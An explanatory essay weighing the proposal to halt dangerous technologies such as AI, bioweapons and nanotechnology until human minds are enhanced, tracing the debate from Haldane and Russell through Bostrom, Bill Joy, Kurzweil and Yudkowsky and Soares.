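# Giving up dangerous technologies until human minds are enhanced: the arguments for and against

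## What the proposal says and what it assumes

Relinquishment means deliberately not developing a technology, or not pursuing the knowledge behind it, because it seems too dangerous. The computer scientist Bill Joy made the term familiar in an essay in 2000. Some thinkers have proposed that humanity hold back its most dangerous technologies until people are wiser or more intelligent than they are now. In its simplest form, the proposal is to stop developing these technologies, improve people, and then decide whether to resume.

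The technologies at issue have changed over the decades, starting with nuclear weapons. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), the philosophers Persson and Savulescu added biological weapons, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules), artificial intelligence and cyberterrorism. They expected that perhaps millions of people would gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century. More recently the argument has centred on AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect advanced AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. They want to halt its development worldwide and favour enhancing human researchers during the halt.

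People can support one part of the proposal without the rest. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares invite readers who dislike the idea of enhancement to support the AI shutdown anyway. Many others would welcome enhancement but want no ban. The arguments below concern the combination, a ban that lasts until human minds are enhanced.

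### Three kinds of restraint

Giving up a technology for good is easier to defend for a single weapon than for technology in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or permanent and drastic damage to its prospects. Humanity would do that damage to its own prospects if it stopped inventing altogether. Bostrom's earlier *Existential Risks* (2002) counted "technological arrest" as a disaster in its own right.

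Conditional relinquishment is meant to be temporary, but the law that imposes it may not say so. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to favour building superintelligence (a machine far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task) after some very long delay. A treaty with no end date could serve as a permanent ban or as a conditional one, which its supporters would repeal once people existed who could handle the technology.

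Both policies differ from what Bostrom's 2002 paper called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous kind. Bostrom doubted that bans could be fully effective. If a technology has large commercial potential and needs neither rare materials nor big factories, then in a world of many independent powers somebody will probably develop it. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single release of self-replicating machines into the environment could end humanity. On this view, governments and researchers can still influence the pace and order of development, so that vaccines and sensors, for instance, arrive before new biological weapons. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* describes the idea as having been, from the start,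 an alternative to slowing technological progress as a whole.

People who accept this principle can still disagree about which technologies to speed up. Bostrom's 2002 list included intelligence augmentation, which fits the proposal. It also included superintelligence, because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and that having it early would help with the other risks. Yudkowsky and Soares put superintelligence last among the technologies to develop.

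One can think of conditional relinquishment as an extreme form of differential development, in which work on the dangerous technology stops entirely until enhancement is in place as a protection. It is a much more demanding policy, because it fails if anyone builds the technology even a year too early. A government that only tries to slow hazardous research, and delays it by five years, can use that time whatever happens next.

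### What would have to improve

Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, define cognitive enhancement as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities by improving the systems that process information inside or outside the head. These capacities include perception, attention, understanding, memory and reasoning. The definition covers drugs, implants and genetic engineering, but also schooling, caffeine, the World Wide Web and academic peer review.

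By that standard, humanity has been enhancing itself for a long time, and the condition for ending a ban that lasted only until "cognitive enhancement" would already be met. The proposal therefore needs a threshold. Strong cognitive enhancement means an increase in intelligence large enough to turn an average person into a genius, or a genius into someone of unprecedented ability. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind researchers one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. The biomedical methods that Bostrom and Roache surveyed in 2009 typically improved performance on some laboratory task by 10 to 20 per cent, and it was unclear how much of that improvement carried over into ordinary life.

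Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, says that people morally enhance themselves if they change themselves in a way that they can reasonably expect to leave them with better motives, taken together, than they would otherwise have had. A pill might do this, and so might honest reflection on one's own prejudices. Douglas's examples are a weaker aversion to certain racial groups and a weaker impulse to violence. Persson and Savulescu single out altruism and a sense of justice. Douglas does not claim that people with better motives will always act better, which is a real limitation if the worry is what people do with weapons.

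Some philosophers doubt that cognitive and moral enhancement are separate projects. Carter and Gordon argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that anyone trying to enhance a person's cognition must partly aim at certain moral goods, because a mind cannot flourish without them.

Wisdom is harder to define. Philosophers disagree about its nature, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) reports a consensus that the wise person has a good grasp of how to live well. The entry quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's list of what such a person needs to understand, which includes the most important goals in life, how to reach them without sacrificing too much, the dangers in the way, the limits that nobody can avoid, and when a goal has been sufficiently achieved.

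Intelligence alone does not supply all this. It helps people reach whatever goals they have, so a very intelligent person with a foolish goal reaches it sooner. Aristotle made a related point about the philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras, who knew remarkable and difficult things but not what was good for them.

Psychologists find a similar gap when they try to measure intelligence and wisdom. According to *How Wisdom Emerges from Intellectual Development*, measures of intelligence such as reasoning and vocabulary correlate only moderately, at about 0.3, with measures of wisdom such as the ability to integrate several points of view. This means that about 9 per cent (0.3 squared) of the variation in one goes along with variation in the other. The same paper lists reasoning as one ingredient of wisdom, along with knowledge of the people and situations involved, solutions that balance everyone's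 interests, and the motivation to act on them. A treatment that raised reasoning ability might leave that motivation unchanged. *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership, Sustainability, Inequality* likewise finds that general cognitive ability does not necessarily produce the sensitivity to context that wise reasoning requires.

This matters for how a ban could end. Psychologists have standard tests of intelligence. They also have tests of wisdom, but the philosopher Jason Swartwood, whose work the Stanford entry discusses, argues that these do not measure practical wisdom, an ideal that data alone cannot define. Countries that had agreed to wait until humanity was wise would struggle to agree on whether it had become so. It is more practical to wait for a rise in intelligence, or perhaps in altruism, and hope that wisdom comes with it.

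### The argument in five claims

Put as an argument, the proposal depends on five claims:

1. Destructive power is growing faster than people's ability to use it well.
2. Enhancing people would close the gap.
3. The same enhancement would not speed up the danger more than the protection.
4. A ban on the dangerous technology can hold until the enhancement arrives.
5. The harm that the ban avoids is greater than the cost of waiting.

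The proposal assumes that technological power is growing faster than human foresight and restraint. More powerful technology would be no great worry if foresight and restraint kept up with it. Persson and Savulescu think they have not, because human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, where people could affect only their immediate surroundings and the immediate future. If the gap were stable or shrinking, enhancement might still be worth having, but nobody would need to ban anything while waiting for it.

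Enhancement can close the gap only if enhanced people can do something that people today cannot. For Yudkowsky and Soares, that something is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity want. They think the problem can be solved in principle, but they compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell feeling that they had found the secret of gold from actually finding it. They hope that somewhat smarter people could tell the difference, though they call the prospects of such a plan very uncertain. If enhancement did not close the gap, a ban tied to enhancement would end at the wrong time, and its supporters would have to find another condition for ending it or make it permanent.

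Smarter people also invent things, including weapons, so the net effect of enhancement matters. Persson and Savulescu argue that faster science makes things worse in one respect, by making the misuse of weapons of mass destruction more likely, and that cognitive enhancement adds to this risk until effective moral enhancement exists. They still don't think cognitive enhancement should wait, because the search for moral enhancement may depend on it. But if the danger grew faster than the protection, the world would be in a worse position when the ban ended than when it began.

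How long the ban must last depends on the enhancement. Scientists need time to develop the techniques; if the techniques work on embryos, the children need time to grow up; and then the enhanced people need time to do their work. Yudkowsky and Soares allow a significant number of years, or decades, for the work alone. They say the plan cannot run alongside AI development, because even enhanced researchers would probably not solve alignment under the pressure of a race. A ban that broke early could be worse than no ban, because careless countries would get the technology first if only the careful ones had stopped developing it.

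While humanity withholds a technology, people go on dying of diseases it might have cured, and other catastrophes remain possible. How much this background risk matters depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, a choice is good or bad according to its effects on people who already exist, or who will exist whatever anyone chooses, and for most of them a fifty-year delay would last the rest of their lives. An impersonal view also counts the good of all possible future people, so fifty years seems short compared with the loss of every later generation. On either view, a ban that worked exactly as intended could still be a mistake if the delay did more harm than it prevented.

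The claims are also in tension. A larger enhancement is more likely to close the gap, but it will probably take longer to develop, so the ban has to hold for longer and more is lost by waiting. A ban that is too broad might even block the enhancement itself. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that holding back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready would threaten the development of moral enhancement.

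The argument needs all five claims, so anyone should be less confident in the argument than in any single claim. If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true and the five were independent, the chance that all were true would be about 33 per cent (0.8^5). The claims are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration. A plan with a one-in-three chance may still be better than the alternatives if those are bad enough, and Yudkowsky and Soares defend their own plan on roughly these grounds.

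Different cases test different parts of the proposal. The warnings of Bertrand Russell, Joy and Bostrom bear on whether human power is growing faster than the judgement to use it. The dispute between Persson and Savulescu and the philosopher John Harris, and the evidence on whether smarter people make the world safer, test whether enhancement would close that gap without adding to the danger. The plan of Yudkowsky and Soares raises the same question for AI and adds the problem of enforcing a halt. The biology of enhancement determines how long a ban would have to last, and the record on biological weapons, recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) and AI gives some idea of how long a ban can last. Bostrom's 2026 model estimates the losses from waiting.

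## Power outrunning wisdom: the argument from Russell to Bostrom

People were already arguing a century ago about whether humanity has more power than it can handle. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who had fought in the First World War, compared humanity with science to a baby with a box of matches in *Daedalus, or Science and the Future* (1923), a paper he first read to a Cambridge society. But he argued that the danger might do humanity good. Idealists had called for an end to war for centuries, he said, but nobody acted while any alternative remained. Then chemists and the pioneers of flight made war so terrible that governments set up the League of Nations. On this view, applied science makes injustices worse until ordinary people find them unbearable and end them.

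Haldane conceded that humanity might need another world war or two to learn the lesson. He thought that if such a war ruined the chance of organising the whole planet, humanity might have to wait two thousand years for another chance, a short time on a geological scale.

He discussed both parts of the modern proposal in his paper but did not connect them. He asked whether people could stop scientific research and thought it unlikely, because capitalists wanted the profits and nations wanted an advantage over their rivals. He also imagined a future in which most children grow outside the womb and come from a few selected parents, so that each generation produces more first-class music and has fewer convictions for theft than the last.

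The weak point is that people can learn from a mistake only if some of them survive it, which is possible after a war that kills millions but not after extinction.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell was less hopeful. In *Icarus, or The Future of Science* (1924), he replied that science gives people more power to satisfy their desires but does not change those desires. Dogs overeat because they inherited the appetite of wolves, which often went hungry. Similarly, people have kept their instincts for power and rivalry while science has made it much easier to act on them.

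Russell argued that science serves the purposes rulers already have, because they control how it is used, and he thought those purposes were mostly bad. He blamed rivalry more than greed. Two oil companies that only wanted money would merge, but their owners want to beat each other, as football teams do. In his view, science makes people's kindly impulses more effective, but it makes people without such impulses "more cleverly diabolic".

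Russell's predictions are awkward for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by enhancing people. He expected physiologists to learn how to control emotion, and he imagined a secret society of them kidnapping the world's rulers and injecting them with a substance that would make them benevolent. But the physiologists would have to inject themselves first, or they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by making soldiers fiercer. He expected eugenics to go wrong too, because ordinary officials would run it once idealists had won the reform. He approved of sterilising people to reduce "imbecility", but thought that governments would probably, in time, treat political opposition as proof of it.

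Russell did not propose to stop science. His one solid hope was that a single group, perhaps the United States, would come to dominate the world, and that its rule would slowly turn into an orderly world government. He was not sure this would be better than the collapse of civilisation. He explains why more power need not bring better purposes, but his argument does not rule out that they could improve for other reasons.

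### The urn of inventions

Russell mainly feared rulers and nations. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked more generally whether there might be a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that discovers it.

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls do some harm or mix harm with benefit, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

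Nuclear weapons show what he means by luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this in 1933, when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough for anyone to cause a nuclear explosion, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. No government could have removed all the metal and glass from the world. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

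The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

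- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few of them (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability. The last column of the table below gives his view on whether better motives would help, except in the Type-0 row, where the answer follows from the definition.

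| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Would better motives help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with extreme motives bring it about | Easy nuclear bombs | Very little, unless almost nobody with such motives remains |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a devastating capability | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Yes, because changing a few states could be enough |
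| Type-2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Only if the private gain is small |
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden danger and causes devastation by accident | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | No, because nobody intends any harm |

Expert calculations about new weapons have gone wrong before, which makes the Type-0 case less far-fetched than it sounds. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

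For Type-1 dangers, Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. It could be one, hundreds or many thousands. If the threshold is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one and 100,000, halving the number of such people would bring it below the threshold in only about 6 per cent of cases (log₁₀ 2 divided by 5). If one person is enough, the number would have to fall to zero.

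Bostrom thinks that people can sensibly give up particular technologies, such as laser methods of enriching uranium, but he puts more weight on policing and global governance. He describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. It would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He admits that it could help tyrants stay in power. His paper gives good reasons to fear new technology but little reason to think that improving people would be enough.

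### The arithmetic of many actors

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) focuses on individuals and small groups, as Bill Joy had in 2000. As people understand the world better, they build more powerful tools, which let ordinary people do more good and more harm. Anders Behring Breivik murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, and the question is how many someone like him could kill with the tools of 2050. Nielsen calls a cheap, simple method by which a small group could do catastrophic damage a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people are likely to find one eventually.

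Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) gives a rough history of this trend. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, though only by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he thinks, bioengineering had plausibly enabled smaller actors to cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost. He draws the trend as a rising curve without data, and calls such graphs aids to intuition.

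An example with invented figures shows how the risk of catastrophe grows with the number of actors. Suppose that 1,000 groups could each cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.99999^1,000, or about 1 per cent. Over 50 years it is 1 − 0.99999^50,000, or about 39 per cent. With 10,000 groups at the same individual risk, the yearly chance is almost 10 per cent and the 50-year chance is over 99 per cent.

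Better motives would lower each group's chance of causing a catastrophe. Halving that chance cuts the 50-year risk from 39 to 22 per cent if there are 1,000 groups, but only from 99 to 92 per cent if there are 10,000. So improving people's motives reduces the risk much more if it happens before the dangerous capability has spread.

Now suppose that the number of groups doubles every five years. If a single round of enhancement made every group ten times less dangerous, the yearly risk would fall to a tenth and then return to its original level in about 17 years (5 × log₂ 10). To keep the risk constant, each group would have to become half as dangerous every five years, which a single round would not achieve. But people could use those 17 years to build defences or to stop the capability from spreading.

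The doubling is the most questionable assumption, because access to a dangerous technology does not always spread. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, largely because fissile material is hard to get. Groups are not really independent either, since one attack can inspire others or lead governments to tighten controls on everyone.

### Has wisdom kept pace?

Wisdom has no agreed measure, so nobody can show whether power is growing faster. Defenders of the claim can reply that they don't need to, because Bostrom's version requires only that motives remain varied and control remains incomplete. The practical question is whether people have managed dangerous technology safely, and nuclear weapons are the best test so far.

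No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But Nielsen credits two Soviet officers with each preventing a full-scale nuclear exchange. Vasili Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and in 1983 Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Nobody can know what would have happened with other men on duty. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a set of near-misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also cites the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the probability of war was very low throughout.

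The 81 years without nuclear use can't settle this disagreement. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of getting through them would have been under 2 per cent, so a risk that high is hard to believe. At 1 per cent a year the chance would have been 44 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it would have been 92 per cent, so the record fits either of these lower figures. A steady risk of 1 per cent a year would make nuclear use more likely than not over the next 81 years.

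We also have little evidence of what small groups would do with such weapons, since as far as anyone knows none has ever had one, though some have wanted them. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen 2025) describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, whose leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. They made the nerve gas sarin, worked on biological weapons and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. Their attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, and they would have killed far more if they had been more competent.

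Critics can also point out that norms and institutions have improved, a point Nielsen (2023) takes seriously in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Over the past four centuries, as science gave individuals more power, violence between people fell and life became safer. Nielsen uses the term "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the view that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are.

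There is evidence for this optimism. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and Du Pont, the largest manufacturer, supported the change after years of work on substitutes. More recently, scientists working towards mirror bacteria (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise) publicly gave up that work before anyone had made one. Their decision showed foresight, and they made it without any enhancement of their minds.

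The defenders' best reply is that violence has fallen among people in general, but the danger comes from the few most destructive people and from crises between states. A society can become much gentler on average and still contain a group like Aum Shinrikyo. Institutions are also slow. It took decades to understand the damage to the ozone layer. People understood the danger of nuclear war, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom estimates that the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms.

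Protective technology grows too. Haldane's matches are still dangerous, but people have made buildings safer with better materials, fire codes and alarms. Nielsen reports that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. A similar approach might work against engineered diseases. Nielsen notes, half in jest, that space in a high-security biological laboratory costs only a small multiple of property in San Francisco, so a rich society could protect its buildings if it were frightened enough.

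But a defence may not exist, or may not arrive in time. Bostrom suggests that there may be no protective technology against nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu make the broader claim that it is generally easier to harm than to benefit. In biology, the same knowledge can often be used to do either. Doctors want viruses that can carry genes into a patient without provoking the immune system, and a weapon-maker would want that ability too.

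Much therefore depends on how fast new dangers appear. Nielsen has considerable faith that people would cope with them as they arose if superintelligence were not coming, and he wrote in 2024 that he would then probably leave the problem to later generations. He fears that superintelligence could uncover new threats ten or a hundred times faster, while treaties and building codes would still take years to change. Enhancing people does not much reassure him either, because he expects more intelligent humans to find recipes for ruin sooner too.

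## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment in 2000

Haldane doubted that anyone could stop scientific research, and Russell did not propose to try, but Bill Joy did. In April 2000 Joy, a founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published a long warning in *Wired*, a magazine that usually celebrated new technology. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traced his worry to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots and become nearly immortal. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a passage about people coming to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends, and Joy was troubled to find some merit in its reasoning.

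### Why genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Joy chose these three technologies because their products might copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered virus or a microscopic machine could multiply. If one doubled every hour and had enough to feed on, there would be more than a billion after 30 hours (2^30). Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that runaway copying on a network could at worst bring the network down, but he feared much greater damage in the physical world.

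Joy's main worry about genetic engineering was that someone would create a plague, whether in war, by accident or as an act of terror. Nanotechnologists hoped to build "assemblers", molecular machines that could make almost any product cheaply. The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea, had himself warned that tough artificial bacteria could outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a scenario that nanotechnologists called "gray goo". The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared humans facing competition from robots to South America's marsupials, which northern mammals almost wiped out after the Panama isthmus joined the two continents. Joy had spent 20 years trying to make computers reliable and had not succeeded, and he did not trust engineers to do better with intelligent robots.

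He also thought these technologies would be much easier to obtain than nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear bomb requires rare materials, and for years it also required closely guarded information. Joy expected the new technologies to require neither rare materials nor large facilities. Knowledge alone would be enough, and people can copy knowledge freely. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit and had no financial reason to publicise the dangers.

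The danger Joy saw in plagues and nanomachines is largely what Bostrom later called a Type-1 danger, in which a few people with extreme motives can cause mass destruction. Robots fit this category less well, because Joy feared that they might displace humanity even if everyone who built them meant well. Making engineers kinder would therefore not remove that danger, though making them more capable might.

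Joy thought that advances in computing would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that the breakthrough to assemblers would quite likely come within 20 years. He wanted people to decide early because the last step might be sudden. He used the atomic bomb as an example of deciding late. American scientists had started work on it because they feared Hitler would get one, but they continued after Germany surrendered, and Joy thought the most likely reason was momentum. In 1946 the United States proposed handing nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

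### What Joy wanted to give up

Joy considered two other ways to avoid the danger. People could settle other planets, but most would stay behind, and the settlers might take the same problems with them. Engineers could also build shields. Drexler had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy thought it might attack the biosphere itself, and that shields against plagues and robots would not be ready in time. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote.

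Joy did not say exactly which technologies, or which kinds of knowledge, people should give up. He approved of golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, if its developers took proper care, so he cannot have wanted to end all genetic engineering. He thought people might understand what to give up once they agreed on what they wanted and where they were headed. They had no such agreement, so his proposal left the hardest decision open.

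This vagueness is a serious problem for enforcement. Joy pointed out that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it is to verify that people have stopped. Nuclear weapons were comparatively simple to monitor because inspectors could measure radioactivity and more or less separate military from commercial uses. A laboratory that studies a virus to make a vaccine may look much like one that studies it to make a weapon.

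Joy proposed a verification system like that for biological weapons, but on a scale never tried before and covering the internet as well as physical sites. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which he cited as a precedent, has no inspectors of its own. Companies would have to open their work to inspection, so they would need new protection for their trade secrets. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle when necessary, even at great personal sacrifice. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

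### A ban with nothing to wait for

Joy wrote that humanity's new powers would be far less troubling if it had gained more collective wisdom over the past few thousand years. He looked for that wisdom in ethics, and named no enhancement that would end the ban. He took from the Dalai Lama the idea that people should live with love and compassion and feel responsible for everyone. He took from the French writer Jacques Attali the ideal of fraternity, in which each person's happiness is bound up with the happiness of others. He also wanted a wide public discussion, and suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences on arms control.

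Persuading people to be more compassionate is a kind of moral enhancement, but Joy set no level of compassion at which research could resume. Religious teachers have recommended compassion for thousands of years, and Joy gave no reason to expect people to become much more compassionate soon.

Biological enhancement would have been awkward for Joy, because genetic engineering was on his list. He feared that people might use it to turn themselves into several unequal species, which would threaten the idea of equality on which democracy rests. Anyone who wants a ban to last until people are enhanced faces a similar difficulty if the ban covers all genetic engineering. It would also stop germline editing (changing genes in embryos, eggs or sperm so that the change is inherited), which is one way of producing more intelligent people. A ban only on making new pathogens would still allow germline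 editing.

### Kurzweil's narrower bans

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with much of Joy's view of the dangers and often defended him against people who thought the technologies he feared were impossible. They disagreed about how much technology to give up.

Kurzweil thought that a ban on a whole field such as nanotechnology could not work, because engineers throughout industry were making things smaller for many reasons and there was no single project to cancel. He argued that if governments banned the field anyway, the work would go underground, terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise, and everyone else would lose the benefits. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might one day misuse the technology.

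Kurzweil accepted narrow bans. Drexler's Foresight Institute had proposed one on nanomachines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another would forbid replicating machines from carrying their own instructions. They would have to fetch them from a secure central server, so their operators could stop them by withholding the instructions. This would not work for ordinary bacteria, which carry their DNA inside them. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance, so his proposals offered people little if any more privacy than Joy's.

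He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can work. He estimated that the damage they did was much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He admitted that viruses rarely kill anyone, but thought that people would respond far more intensely to something lethal. That may be true, but deaths from a plague are irreversible, unlike the loss of files that a company has backed up.

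Joy had anticipated some of these objections. He granted that the new technologies might cure most diseases and lengthen lives, but he did not think near-immortality was worth a greater risk of extinction. His answer to the problem of underground work was weaker, because it relied on whistleblowers and inspectors, who can only help in places that let them operate.

Within five years, Joy and Kurzweil had found a restriction they both supported. Scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed 50 million people in 1918, and the US government had published its full genome online. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called publishing the genome extremely foolish. They wrote that an atomic bomb in a modern city might kill a million people, while a highly contagious virus could kill tens of millions and be made without plutonium. They argued that scientists could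 have published particular findings, such as the effect of a key mutation, and shared the full sequence only under security guarantees. They also called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

That restriction is similar in scale to what Kurzweil had recommended. Joy told Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, that handling some information differently would greatly reduce the risk without much loss of innovation. He did not expect humanity to become extinct this century, but said it might make "a pretty big mess". He had also become more hopeful about shields, at least against disease, and his venture capital firm had raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparedness.

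In his 2006 talk *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy was still not optimistic about technology in general. He argued that people cannot solve the problem of managing technology with more technology, because it gives more power to those who would abuse it. He still wanted moral progress, but he also proposed a market mechanism in which companies would have to insure themselves against the catastrophes their products might cause, making the most dangerous products too expensive to sell. The scheme would work better for moderate disasters than for the ones he feared most, because an insurer that would go bankrupt in a global catastrophe has little reason to charge for the full damage.

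### More and McGinnis on going faster

The philosopher Max More rejected relinquishment almost entirely in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised them wealth, health and military strength. Governments had failed to stop even the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. If only responsible people gave the technologies up, the hateful and the power-hungry would have them to themselves. More also thought a ban would lead to authoritarian control and still fail, though he left that argument for another essay.

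Joy's best answer to the charge that relinquishment is unilateral disarmament is the American decision to abandon biological weapons without preconditions. As he explained it, such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that invents them also helps its enemies get them. This is a good reason not to invent a new pathogen, but not a reason to give up vaccines or detectors, which a country needs whatever its enemies do.

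More's moral objection was that relinquishment would leave people to die of disease and old age, which he called the "serial extinction" of humanity. He thought relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and the growth of human abilities more than mere survival. That is a weak reason to accept a risk of extinction, because extinction would also end learning and growth.

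Joy feared that people who moved their minds into machines might lose their humanity. More thinks people who choose to enhance themselves lose nothing by it. He expected them to absorb computers and sensors into their bodies, so they would never face a separate race of machines. But the dispute about what counts as human has little bearing on Joy's fear of plagues, which could kill enhanced and unenhanced people alike.

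More proposed the enhancement that Joy left out. In the Extropy Institute essay, he recommended using new technologies to refine human emotions and remove inherited irrationality and destructiveness. He expected this to protect people from the corrupting effects of power. Neither man proposed a ban that would last until people were enhanced, although Joy supported a ban and More the enhancement.

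Ten years later, the law professor John McGinnis considered relinquishment for AI alone in *Accelerating AI* (2010) and concluded that a legal ban would not work. There are only a few ways to build nuclear bombs, and all of them need a large infrastructure, yet international institutions still cannot verify that countries have stopped building them. There are many possible routes to advanced AI, and he thought people could do the research in a garage. He did not expect Joy's oath to help. He expected many scientists to refuse it because they did not share Joy's fears, governments to stop others from keeping it, and industry to pay well for breaking it. Even willing scientists, he argued, could not predict which discoveries would lead to dangerous machines.

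Companies now train the most capable AI systems in huge data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find much more easily than a few programmers in a garage. But the military and commercial incentives that McGinnis described have grown.

He wanted the US government to speed up safe AI instead. Expert panels would award grants, as they do at the National Institutes of Health, to projects that both advanced AI and included safeguards. If safe systems kept their lead, people could use them to guard against dangerous ones and to spot the risks of other new technologies early. This is differential technological development, with safe AI as one of the protective technologies.

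The plan depends on safe AI being fairly easy to build. McGinnis reasoned that machines have no evolutionary history to make them selfish, so the main danger is that they will be indifferent to human welfare. He thought programmers could fix this by making the machines weigh human values. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. If they are right, grants that advance AI and safety together could bring the danger sooner.

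### Joy's forecasts after 26 years

Assemblers did not arrive within 20 years. Pethokoukis writes in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* that self-replicating nanomachines are still science fiction, and that nanotechnology has become mostly a branch of materials science, with uses such as waterproof fabrics and scratch-resistant coatings. A ban on the whole field in 2000 would have deprived people of these products without making them safer, because nobody could build self-replicating nanomachines anyway.

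The US government started its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 but never pursued Drexler's machines. Pethokoukis, who dislikes Joy's essay, suggests that the dangers it described may have been one reason. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) pointed out that a warning can prevent the future it describes by rousing people to act. They thought Joy overlooked the governments, markets and protest movements that restrain technology. In the 1950s enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators and worried neighbours nearly halted the spread of nuclear power.

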